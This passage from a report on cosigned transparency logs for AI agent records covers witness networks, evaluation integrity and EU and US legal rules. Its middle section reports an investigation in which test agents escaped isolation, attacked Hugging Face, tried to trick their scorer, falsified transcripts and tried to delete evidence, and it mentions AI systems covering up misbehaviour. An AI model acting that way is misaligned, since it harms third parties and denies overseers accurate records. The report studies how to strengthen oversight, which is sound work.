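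The simplest remedy is to store the old policy with the record and check the record against that policy. But someone may since have stolen a retired key and used it to forge a cosignature with an old date. If the firm's log is still running, the firm can also ask current witnesses to cosign a new checkpoint, then prove that the checkpoint includes tx-19. This would confirm that the current log contains the email's entry, but the customer would still depend on the old cosignatures for the 2026 date.

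### Witnesses that stay online

If too few witnesses respond, verifiers will reject the log's new checkpoints. The agent can keep working, but the entries it adds can still be edited until enough witnesses respond.

Suppose each of ten witnesses is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that requires all ten would fail almost 10% of the time, while one that requires any seven would fail about two times in a million. The second figure depends on the witnesses being hosted separately, because one cloud outage could take several offline at once.

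An operator could also falsely blame missing cosignatures on a witness outage. If its log has none for three hours on 6 March, a reader can't tell from the gap whether the witnesses were offline, refused to sign, or never received a request. A witness that publishes its refusals, as in the Agent Record, would help to settle this.

Uptime records would also help. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* is a free service that sends a test checkpoint to a witness and checks for a fresh, valid signature. Geomys recommends testing from several locations and raising an alarm only if all of them get errors for more than 15 minutes. Anyone who ran this test regularly and kept the results could compare them with the firm's excuse. But the test always uses the same checkpoint, so it does not show whether the witness would reject a rewritten log.

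### Who runs witnesses today

The Witness Network is the main service that connects logs with public witnesses. It collects witnesses and keeps open lists of logs, which the witnesses load automatically. To add a log to a list, its operator submits a pull request (a proposed change to a public file) with the log's key, a contact address and the expected number of requests per day. Valsorda did this for the keyserver and got "a handful of witnesses".

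These are the operators and groups described above, with their reported status:

| Operator or group | Witnesses | Status | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric, cloud witnesses | One for development, one for staging | Production version in preparation | Best effort, or a service agreement on request |
| Google's TrustFabric, ArmoredWitness | 15 devices | In operation | Custodians host the devices |
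| IPng Networks | One for testing, one for staging | Production version under construction, with no launch date | Best effort until December 2029 |
| Geomys | One for staging | In operation | No staff on call, but plans to continue |
| Sigsum's production policy | Three, from companies with one parent | In production (February 2026) | Sigsum keeps the published policy unchanged |

A staging witness is for testing a system before real use, so several of these witnesses are good enough for an experiment with agent logs. But a firm should hesitate to promise a customer that the witnesses will still have the necessary keys and data in five years.

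Capacity depends on how firms organise their logs. Judging by their names, one Witness Network staging list allows 10 requests per second for 4,000 logs, and another allows 100 per second for 40,000 logs. Both limits average one request per log every 400 seconds. IPng's staging witness accepts 100 requests per second, and IPng has tested it with up to 600 per second and 50,000 logs.

If 500 agents each had a log and requested a cosignature every five seconds, they would use all 100 requests per second. The Agent Record's 600 agents, each making one request every five minutes, would need only two per second. A firm with many agents could put all their entries in a single log, which would need one request every five seconds no matter how many agents the firm ran. Salted hashes would keep each customer's entries private from other customers.

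Google hosts several witnesses, so the commenter on halo-record who objected that "no big name is hosting a witness" was only partly right. But there is no evidence that Google or any other major institution witnesses the logs of AI agents. Transparency.dev lists the logs for OmniWitness, the earlier network from which ArmoredWitness grew, and they mostly concern software, such as Go packages, Android builds and firmware. The witnesses of the Agent Record's registry remain unnamed.

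Research on agents gives little sign that outside checking is common. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, but the independence of whoever checked the results was clear in only four. They chose documents for their detailed descriptions, and they measured what the documents disclosed, not what companies do in private. They looked for people or programs that judge an agent's work, which log witnesses don't do. The result is consistent with the objection but supports it only indirectly.

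The objection is much more convincing about present conditions than about whether witnessing can work for agents. Transparency.dev says that log witnesses can serve almost any log, so the firm could submit its log to the Witness Network's testing list without waiting for a new institution. Valsorda, in *Modern Transparency Logs*, calls the witness network the part of a transparency system "you can't build alone", and it is harder to find enough separate owners who will commit to running witnesses in production for years.

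## What would witnessed records add to outside evaluations and incident investigations?

Outside evaluators and investigators usually work from records that the AI company selects and hands over. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes this way of working in unusual detail. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how the company's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

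OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages on a shared software server, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how to trick the program that scored them.

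### The evidence the investigators had

OpenAI supplied the data and set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could ask for more data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which are run records that include the agent's reasoning, and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files.

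The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To estimate how much this search had missed, the investigators sampled 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and only three of those had an author in the set. OpenAI later found six of the fifteen, and estimated from its own larger sample that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

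OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location, and supplied 1,196. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to an agent in the set. METR concluded that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps or stop early. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the true share traceable to an exact action could plausibly be as low as 86%.

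This test resembles Dai and colleagues' comparison of two ledgers, with the message board as the second record. It worked because the agents had left so many messages. In an ordinary incident with one agent and no message board, an investigator would have nothing similar to compare with the transcript.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for places where an agent had seen the current time, for instance in a reply from a website, and spaced the other entries evenly between them. If entry 100 happened at 12:00 and entry 110 at 12:05, this method puts entry 104 at 12:02. But if entry 101 was a command that took four minutes, entry 104 actually happened after 12:04.

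The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But the known times cluster together, so the test provides little evidence of the method's accuracy where they are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

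For three further matters the investigators depended on OpenAI or on the agents:

- OpenAI gave its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no evidence of redaction.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.
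- The agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts in places, and although every case METR found was a small and obvious test, subtler ones may have escaped it.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

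### Two judgements of the same investigation

METR thinks the exercise sets "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. The three visits support that view, because the investigators twice pointed out gaps in their evidence, and each time OpenAI invited them back and answered their questions. The third visit gave them the much larger set of transcripts, which METR believes greatly strengthened the report.

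The investigators received nothing that can prove the transcripts were complete and unaltered, or that the commands they list are the ones that ran. It is therefore also reasonable to take a harsher view, that cooperation after the event is a poor substitute for records that a recorder outside the agents' control signed, chained and timestamped from the start.

The two judgements are compatible, because the first is about OpenAI's conduct and the second is about its records. The harsher one goes too far if it implies that the investigators learned nothing reliable, since tracing 99 of 100 messages is good evidence that few relevant agents were missing. But it identifies a problem that cooperation cannot solve, because OpenAI could only vouch for what it knew. If an agent had altered a transcript without anyone at OpenAI noticing, an honest assurance from the company would still have been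 wrong.

### What cosigned checkpoints would have settled

Suppose OpenAI had hashed every transcript entry with a salt as soon as the harness wrote it. Suppose it had also put the hashes from all its agents in one log, leaving each run's identifier and entry numbers readable, and outside witnesses had cosigned the log every five seconds. The investigators would then have arrived on 29 July with the witnesses' keys and an old checkpoint of the log to compare with what OpenAI gave them.

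Witnessed records would most clearly have helped investigators detect later edits. The runs began on 7 July, but the investigators did not receive the last transcripts until mid-August. With the salts, they could have recomputed the hash of each entry and checked it against the log, instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance about redaction. This check would also have covered edits by the agents. According to OpenAI, the agents got into more of its systems between 13 and 19 July, and METR cannot rule out that they edited transcripts then. A mismatch would have shown that an entry had been changed, but not who changed it.

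The log would also have made missing passages visible. Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off environment on a larger machine, and when a container reverted to an earlier state, the transcript lost its most recent entries. METR estimates that these losses cover 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. If a transcript fell back from 500 entries to 440, the log would still hold the hashes of the last 60. The investigators would know that those entries had existed and when, but they would need a copy that OpenAI had kept outside the container to read them.

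Witnessed records would have given more exact times that did not depend on OpenAI. An entry that is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next was logged between the two, so its logging time would be known to within about five seconds, even where METR's estimates may be hours off. Exact times would help establish the order of events. In one case, three agents seem to have made a discovery before the agent that became known for it, and METR lists inaccurate times as one possible explanation. But ordinary timestamps in the transcripts would have provided most of this benefit without a witness. Cosigning matters only if someone suspects that the operator or an agent changed the times.

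The removal of whole transcripts is harder to detect. OpenAI ran the search that produced the 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators could check the result only through the message board. If the log had an entry for the start of every run, a checkpoint would fix the total number of runs. The investigators could then ask to run the search themselves, on OpenAI's premises, over the full set. OpenAI would need to explain any run in the log without a matching transcript. The investigators could not tell from the hashes alone whether a missing transcript was related to the attack, so they would still need access to the text of the others.

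Witnessing would have added less to the message board. The board was an improvised use of a software server, and nobody at OpenAI had set it up as a log. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and says that by 19 July the agents had administrator access to the system it ran on. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy, but can't rule it out. A cosignature on the copy would have protected it only from 20 July.

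Cosigned transcripts could have helped indirectly, because a transcript records the action that posted each message. If a transcript shows a successful post that is missing from the board, someone probably deleted it. But an investigator would have to separate deleted messages from posts that failed. METR's database of messages from the transcripts contained about 110,000, far more than the board did, and METR attributes most of the excess to failed attempts to post.

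On 13 July agents began to sign instructions to one another on the board, and METR counted 429 signed messages under 19 keys. These signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents posted the keys on the same board. Anyone with full control of the board could have replaced a message, its signature and the key together. Maintainer's Agent Record would class this as "unanchored".

A log witness does not preserve the contents of records. On 6 July, after a security investigation, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which OpenAI says erased all the messages agents had left there. Cosigned hashes of those messages would have proved that they once existed, but would not have recovered the text.

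### What only a witness to the events could have shown

The falsified entries would have passed all of these checks, because the harness would have logged them as it received them and the witnesses would have cosigned them within seconds. The investigators needed a record made somewhere the agents could not reach to learn what the computer really did at those points. The environment side of Dai and colleagues' ledger is such a record. It would have to run outside any machine that an agent might take over, which is hard to ensure when the agents are being tested on their ability to break into software.

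OpenAI made the model, ran the agents and kept the transcripts, so no independent model provider had a copy of the calls. Without one, no other company could confirm what the agents had received and written. The same will be true of most incidents inside an AI developer.

Hugging Face was the natural event witness, since it received the agents' requests and had its own interest in recording them. METR has already used its account as a check and found that the transcripts agree with Hugging Face's report that it cut off access on 13 July. METR also relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for technical details of the attack.

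However, Hugging Face was the victim as well as the witness. By early on 12 July the agents had compromised much of its infrastructure, and an intruder with that access might be able to change logs or use signing keys. If Hugging Face had signed receipts for incoming requests, only receipts that had reached an outside log before the intrusion would still be good evidence, just as when a signing key is stolen. A service that expects to witness hostile agents should therefore keep its signing key on a separate system.

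Besides using the main board, agents exchanged files and other information through outside services. METR thinks this was a small minority of their communication. If a transcript records an exchange like this, a cosigned log would preserve the entry, but only the outside service could confirm what it received.

No kind of witness would have helped the investigators read the evidence, which may have been their largest problem. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), so the investigators had to leave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these analyst agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another did not mention that an agent's proposed code change was plainly malicious and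 deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the analyst agents lied, but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

### Access arrangements since the incident

The companies' later agreements with outside assessors mostly address access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR has also proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

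Such access could solve part of the selection problem. An assessor who can search a company's systems doesn't have to accept transcripts the company chose, and one who is already there when an incident begins can copy records on the first day. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended. But an employee can read a record only as it stands that day. Rights to search and publish don't establish where a record came from or whether it has changed since the run. To establish both, an agreement would have to require commitments during the run and let the assessor get the checkpoints from the witnesses instead of the company.

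According to its *Updates*, METR argued on 6 October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools that observe those systems as security-critical infrastructure. A recorder that feeds a cosigned log is one of these tools. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

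An embedded assessor could serve as a limited witness with little extra effort. Once an hour, its computer could fetch the latest checkpoint of the company's run log, check it against the previous one and store it outside the company. The assessor would see no additional confidential material. It would be much slower than a witness that signs every few seconds, but it would have been fast enough to detect an August change to a July transcript.

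### Tying a reported result to a run

Evaluations raise the same problem before anything has gone wrong. If a company reports that its agent solved 58 of 100 tasks, a reader cannot tell whether the run took place as described. Keita and Homan want conferences to require published research to have a property they call experiment nonrepudiation. A reported result has this property if a tamper-evident record ties the numbers to a specific computation that was carried out, and the author cannot later alter or deny that record.

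Keita and Homan set six requirements for any system that claims to provide this:

- The observer must not change the computation.
- It must never read the dataset.
- It must link the reported numbers to the run that produced them, including evidence that the hardware did a plausible amount of work.
- Any later change to the record must be detectable.
- Someone other than the author must hold the signing key.
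- Anyone must be able to check the record without trusting the author.

Their test system, K-Veritas, works as follows:

1. The author types a short prefix in front of the usual command, for example the one that starts training.
2. An observer program on the author's machine records what the command prints, picks out the results, and hashes the source files before and after the run.
3. It regularly samples the use of the processor, memory and graphics chips.
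4. When the session closes, it hashes all of this into one digest of 64 characters and sends only the digest to an outside service.
5. The service signs the digest, and the author receives a signed report and an archive of the source files.

The service's role is close to that of a timestamp authority, because it never observes the run. The observer program does, but it sits on the author's computer, and Keita and Homan accept that an author who modifies the operating system can feed it false readings. They argue that K-Veritas would still make results harder to invent, because doing so would take real computation or a compromised system instead of just a text editor.

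The hardware readings are meant to expose a script that prints impressive numbers without running the computation. They are informative for long jobs. In one example, a language model trained for 41 minutes, and the readings moved together as they should for a single computation. In another, an evaluation took 1.8 seconds and produced eight readings, which is too few for any judgement, and the K-Veritas report includes that caveat. Readings from agent evaluations may often be just as uninformative, even when the evaluations last for hours, because the agent's model usually runs on somebody else's machines and the local computer has little to do.

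Keita and Homan do not report a measured overhead. They compare it to that of adding a logging library, which is plausible for a program that mostly monitors and hashes. But Shaw's experience with a service that saved every decision before proceeding shows that recording can take up much of a system's time. K-Veritas also has a mode for agents that commits each action before it takes effect, and the overhead of that mode may be closer to that of Shaw's service. The public registry held 43 records in October 2026, so there is little experience of how the system works at scale.

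### Finding the runs that nobody reported

A genuine record of a genuine run can still mislead if the developer ran the test several times and reported the best result. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five tasks. The average score is 50, but the best of five runs will be about 56 on average, and the best of twenty about 59. With a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score, and the worst of five runs will average about 44.

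Keita and Homan list selective reporting among the attacks that their method reduces but does not eliminate. One gap remains because K-Veritas registers an experiment only when the run ends. A developer who dislikes the score partway through could disconnect the machine before then, and the service might never receive a record of the run.

Cosigning the start as well would close much of this gap. Before each run, the developer would add an entry to a log with the names of the agent and the benchmark and a salted hash of the settings. Once witnesses had cosigned a checkpoint that covers the entry, the run could begin. At the end the developer would add the score and a hash of the run record. Four runs might then look like this:

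| Run | Start in the log | Result in the log | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 48 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 51 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Unknown |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 58 |

If the developer publishes only the score of 58, the log will still show two lower scores, which bring the average to about 52. Readers who check the log for starts as well as results will also see that run 3 has no result. It may have crashed, or the developer may have stopped it. Depending on its score, the average of all four runs could be anywhere from 39 to 64. An evaluator could set a rule in advance, for example that a run without a result counts as zero unless the developer provides a partial record that explains the failure.

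In K-Veritas's agent mode, the outside service already signs an opening statement with the start time and the kinds of action that the session must record. If the service also published every opening statement, outsiders could spot sessions that have no signed end.

The method fails if the developer can make a run without logging its start. With a public benchmark, the developer could do fifty private runs, then log a start and submit the answers from the best one as if they were new. To prevent this reuse, the evaluator can wait until witnesses have cosigned the start and then send a random number that decides which tasks the agent gets. The developer could not have predicted the selection, so the old answers would not fit. If the pool of tasks is small, however, the developer could prepare good answers to all of them.

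A developer could also hide a disappointing run by logging it as a software test or by giving the agent a slightly different name each time. AI companies start so many runs that an outsider could not easily tell which ones were serious attempts. The log entry should therefore identify the exact model and benchmark in readable form, and the developer should have to declare before the run starts whether it counts.

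Selection can also happen within a run. The harness might try each task ten times and keep the best answer, which is legitimate if the developer discloses it. Only someone allowed to read the run record would see the retries. A score can also be misleading without any selection. In OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, the scoring did not check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so METR believes that agents could have passed by submitting answers obtained by cheating. Cosigning the start and result and counting every run would not have revealed this problem.

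If the evaluator keeps the tasks private, every run has to request them from the evaluator, who can number the requests and becomes an event witness to each attempt. The developer can't run the test unnoticed as long as the tasks stay secret. But each request sends them to the developer's own harness, which could save a copy, so after the first run the evaluator needs either new tasks or a harness the developer doesn't control.

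## Do laws and standards ask for an outside witness?

The European Union's AI Act requires only the AI systems it classes as high-risk to keep logs, and it does not require anyone outside the operator to sign, check or hold them. The logging duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the AI Act requires

Three provisions set out the logging duties:

- **Article 12** covers the system itself. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime.
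- **Article 19** covers the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and puts its own name on it. The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** covers the deployer, which uses the system. It too must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes, also records.

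Other EU or national law, especially on personal data, can change these periods.

Under Article 12, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring of the system after its sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

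The Act therefore leaves the logs with the provider and the deployer, the two parties whose conduct would probably be in dispute. The minimum retention period is also short for a lawsuit. If a firm lawfully deletes a run record after seven months, a log witness will still have the root hash, but nobody will have the text to check against it.

Many agents fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I lists laws on products such as machinery and medical devices. A law firm's agent that summarises and emails documents probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens the firm's job applicants probably is.

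The duties for Annex III uses were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Annex III uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and Annex I products until 2 August 2028.

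### The claim that the Act already requires proof

Some sellers of signed receipts read more into Article 12. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission discussion site by the maker of Vaara, a receipt tool, distinguishes a record that only its author can vouch for from one a stranger can check. It concludes that the Act "is asking for the second one even where it says the first".

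Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the Act do not mention signatures, hash chains, tamper evidence or an outside party. The post gives a good practical reason to want a stronger law than the Act. A log may become important eighteen months after the event, when a regulator or an injured person is questioning the operator that wrote it.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A seller could cite this provision, but it is aimed at intruders, not at operators who edit their own logs. The Act relies on penalties to deter dishonest providers. A company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine deters only if somebody can show that the record is false, which a witness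 could help to do.

The tool described in the post would not fully meet the post's own standard either. It signs and numbers each action, so a verifier who receives receipts 0 and 2 knows number 1 is missing. But if the operator assigns the numbers, the verifier can't detect an action the operator never numbered.

### What the logging standards add

The Act leaves most technical detail to standards, and two of these deal with logging. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards body CEN, builds on it and maps its requirements to the Act.

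Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final when Smith wrote in June. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20, the final vote, since 28 August 2026. National standards bodies could comment on prEN 18229-1 from 28 May to 27 July, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Zhao found that draft "Under Approval" on 29 September. Its entry in a standards catalogue gives an expected publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

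In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses all three for the reliability of logs:

- An organisation *shall* identify its requirements for protecting integrity, and *shall* design its logging to represent events accurately.
- Log entries *should* have timestamps.
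- Logging *can* include a check that the data is accurate, complete and free of tampering.

Under these clauses, an organisation has to consider integrity but can choose how to protect it. The draft leaves room for an event witness because it allows observers outside the system to supply log entries and an external service to do the logging.

The draft's access rules could make it difficult to use a public log. As VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises them, the organisation decides who may read, write or delete logs, and a third party may have access only if it can keep them secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. A transparency log never deletes an entry, so a firm using one would be wise to submit only salted hashes and keep the text in-house.

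The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), adds a rule on retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. That could take far longer than six months, and an old cosignature would be more useful because the logs it covers would still exist.

For the purposes of Article 12, CEN also defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system stayed within its approved version and purpose. This gives the sellers' reading some support, because the authority is an outsider. But the definition does not require that the authority be able to do this without trusting the provider's log.

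CEN also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which covers much more than whether anyone changed an entry. A hash chain or a cosignature could not establish integrity in this sense. Any requirement to make logs tamper-evident would most likely be in the draft's clause on log protection, 5.4.3, so providers should check its final wording.

Both standards are voluntary. If the Commission cites the European one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Providers can still show compliance another way. A tamper-evidence rule in the standard would therefore influence companies without becoming a direct legal duty.

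### A "MUST" in an internet draft

The clearest demand for tamper evidence comes from the IETF's draft AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which explains how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. AIMS replaced an earlier draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), after an IETF working group adopted it. Adoption gives AIMS more standing than the individual drafts on agent records, although it is still unfinished. The earlier draft's six authors include employees of OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

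Zhao quotes AIMS as saying "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The June 2026 version of AIMS's predecessor, *AI-Auth* (Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), has the same rule. It also lists what each audit event must include, including the agent's identity, the user it acted for, the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time. It leaves the retention period to each operator's security policy.

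The draft does not specify who must be able to detect tampering. An operator could chain its entries, keep the latest hash to itself and argue that it complied, even though its customers could not detect a rewritten chain. As Zhao points out, the minimum fields also omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A record with all the minimum fields might therefore not show where tx-23 went.

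"MUST" here is a condition for claiming that software follows the draft. As Zhao explains, it creates no legal duty. A customer and a supplier could make it binding by writing it into a contract, which should also specify who holds the hashes.

The architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, another IETF draft, includes outside logging, but only as an optional layer. The agent-specific SCITT designs go further by including an outside custodian, but they too bind only those who adopt them.

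### What a court may presume from a seal

A firm might use an outside witness even where no rule requires one, because the witness's seal could help in court. The EU's eIDAS Regulation covers electronic identification and services such as signatures and timestamps. Under Article 41, a court may not reject an electronic timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or because it is not "qualified".

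A qualified timestamp comes from a provider that a national authority has approved and supervises. Courts presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it has not changed, so a party that disputes the timestamp has to produce evidence against it.

A log witness's cosignature ties a root hash to a time, so it seems to fit the regulation's definition of an electronic timestamp. But unless the witness is a qualified provider, the firm gets no presumption and would have to explain to the court how the log works and why the witnesses are trustworthy.

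The firm could combine the two methods by having witnesses cosign the log every few seconds and a qualified provider timestamp the latest root once a day. One timestamp would cover every entry in the tree, so the cost would not grow with the number of emails. The presumption would apply directly only to the root, and an expert might still need to explain the Merkle proof that connects the root to tx-19.

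A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added qualified electronic ledgers, which one or more qualified providers must create and manage. Under Article 45k, courts presume that the records in such a ledger are in the correct order and have kept their integrity. The law relies on supervision of the provider, whereas a quorum of witnesses relies on several signers not colluding. The presumption covers only the records in the ledger, so it does not help to show that the operator submitted every event.

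In the United States, the question usually begins with authentication, which means showing that a record is what a party says it is. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party do this with a written certification instead of calling a witness to testify:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers a record generated by an electronic process or system. A qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result.
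- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hashes, has confirmed the copy.

The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification. Neither rule requires the qualified person to be independent, so the firm's own engineer could certify its agent's log.

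Under Rule 902(14), matching hashes show that the court's copy matches the file the engineer copied from the firm's server, but not that the file had stayed the same since March. A root that witnesses cosigned in March could show that it had. Under Rule 902(13), the engineer has to vouch for the harness, and the other side could cite known faults, such as the tool calls that SWE-agent left out of its saved records.

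| Evidence | Effect in court | What the other side can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosignature or timestamp (EU) | The court can't reject it just for being electronic or unqualified | The date, later changes, truth and completeness |
| Qualified timestamp (EU) | Presumption of the correct time and unchanged data | Truth and completeness; the presumption itself, with evidence |
| Qualified ledger (EU) | Presumption of the correct order and integrity of its records | Truth and completeness; the presumption itself, with evidence |
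| Certified system record (US, 902(13)) | Authentic without live testimony | Reliability, relevance and hearsay |
| Certified copy (US, 902(14)) | Authentic without live testimony | Changes before the copying, and the truth of the contents |

### A genuine seal on a false entry

Suppose a fault in the firm's harness makes it write "confirmed by user" when the confirmation window closes without an answer. On 9 March the agent emails a client's contract to the wrong company, and the harness logs that the user confirmed the email at 14:05. The user was on a flight without internet access at the time. That night, a qualified provider timestamps the log's root.

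When the client sues a year later, the court can presume that the entry existed by the night of 9 March and that nobody has changed it since. This rules out the suspicion that the firm invented the confirmation after the client complained. But the user never confirmed anything, and the timestamp provider could not have known that. Even if the entry had more seals, the airline's records or the user's own laptop would be better evidence of whether the user confirmed.

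### Who would pay without a rule?

A witnessed log helps an operator when it supports the operator's account, because a court or customer has less reason to suspect that it was edited later. But it hurts the operator when it shows a breach such as tx-23, so an operator that expects its records to look bad has little reason to pay for a witness. If careful operators commonly used witnesses, not having one could suggest that an operator expected bad records.

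Even for a careful operator, the benefit may be small. With illustrative figures, suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a dispute worth €1 million, and witnessed logging costs it €10,000 a year, mostly in staff time. The logging pays for itself only if it raises the firm's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, since

0.02 × 0.5 × €1,000,000 = €10,000

If the cost fell to €1,000, an improvement of five points would be enough. Public witnesses currently charge nothing, so most of the saving would have to come from software that is easier to install and run.

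Buyers have a stronger motive, because they bear the loss if a supplier rewrites its records. Zhao advises purchasing teams to ask suppliers who writes each record, whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it, and which record the agent does not write. A supplier has to follow this advice only if the contract requires it. A large buyer could insist on named witnesses, a quorum and a retention period long enough for a lawsuit, but a small one would normally have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

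Insurers could have a similar influence by making witnessed logs a condition of cover or charging less to firms that keep them. Emirdag's draft (the SCITT profile for agent execution) names insurers, regulators and courts among those whose scrutiny agent records must withstand, but this is not evidence that any insurer requires witnessed logs. An insurer would need claims data to show that witnessed logs reduce its costs, and such data can accumulate only after enough firms have used them.
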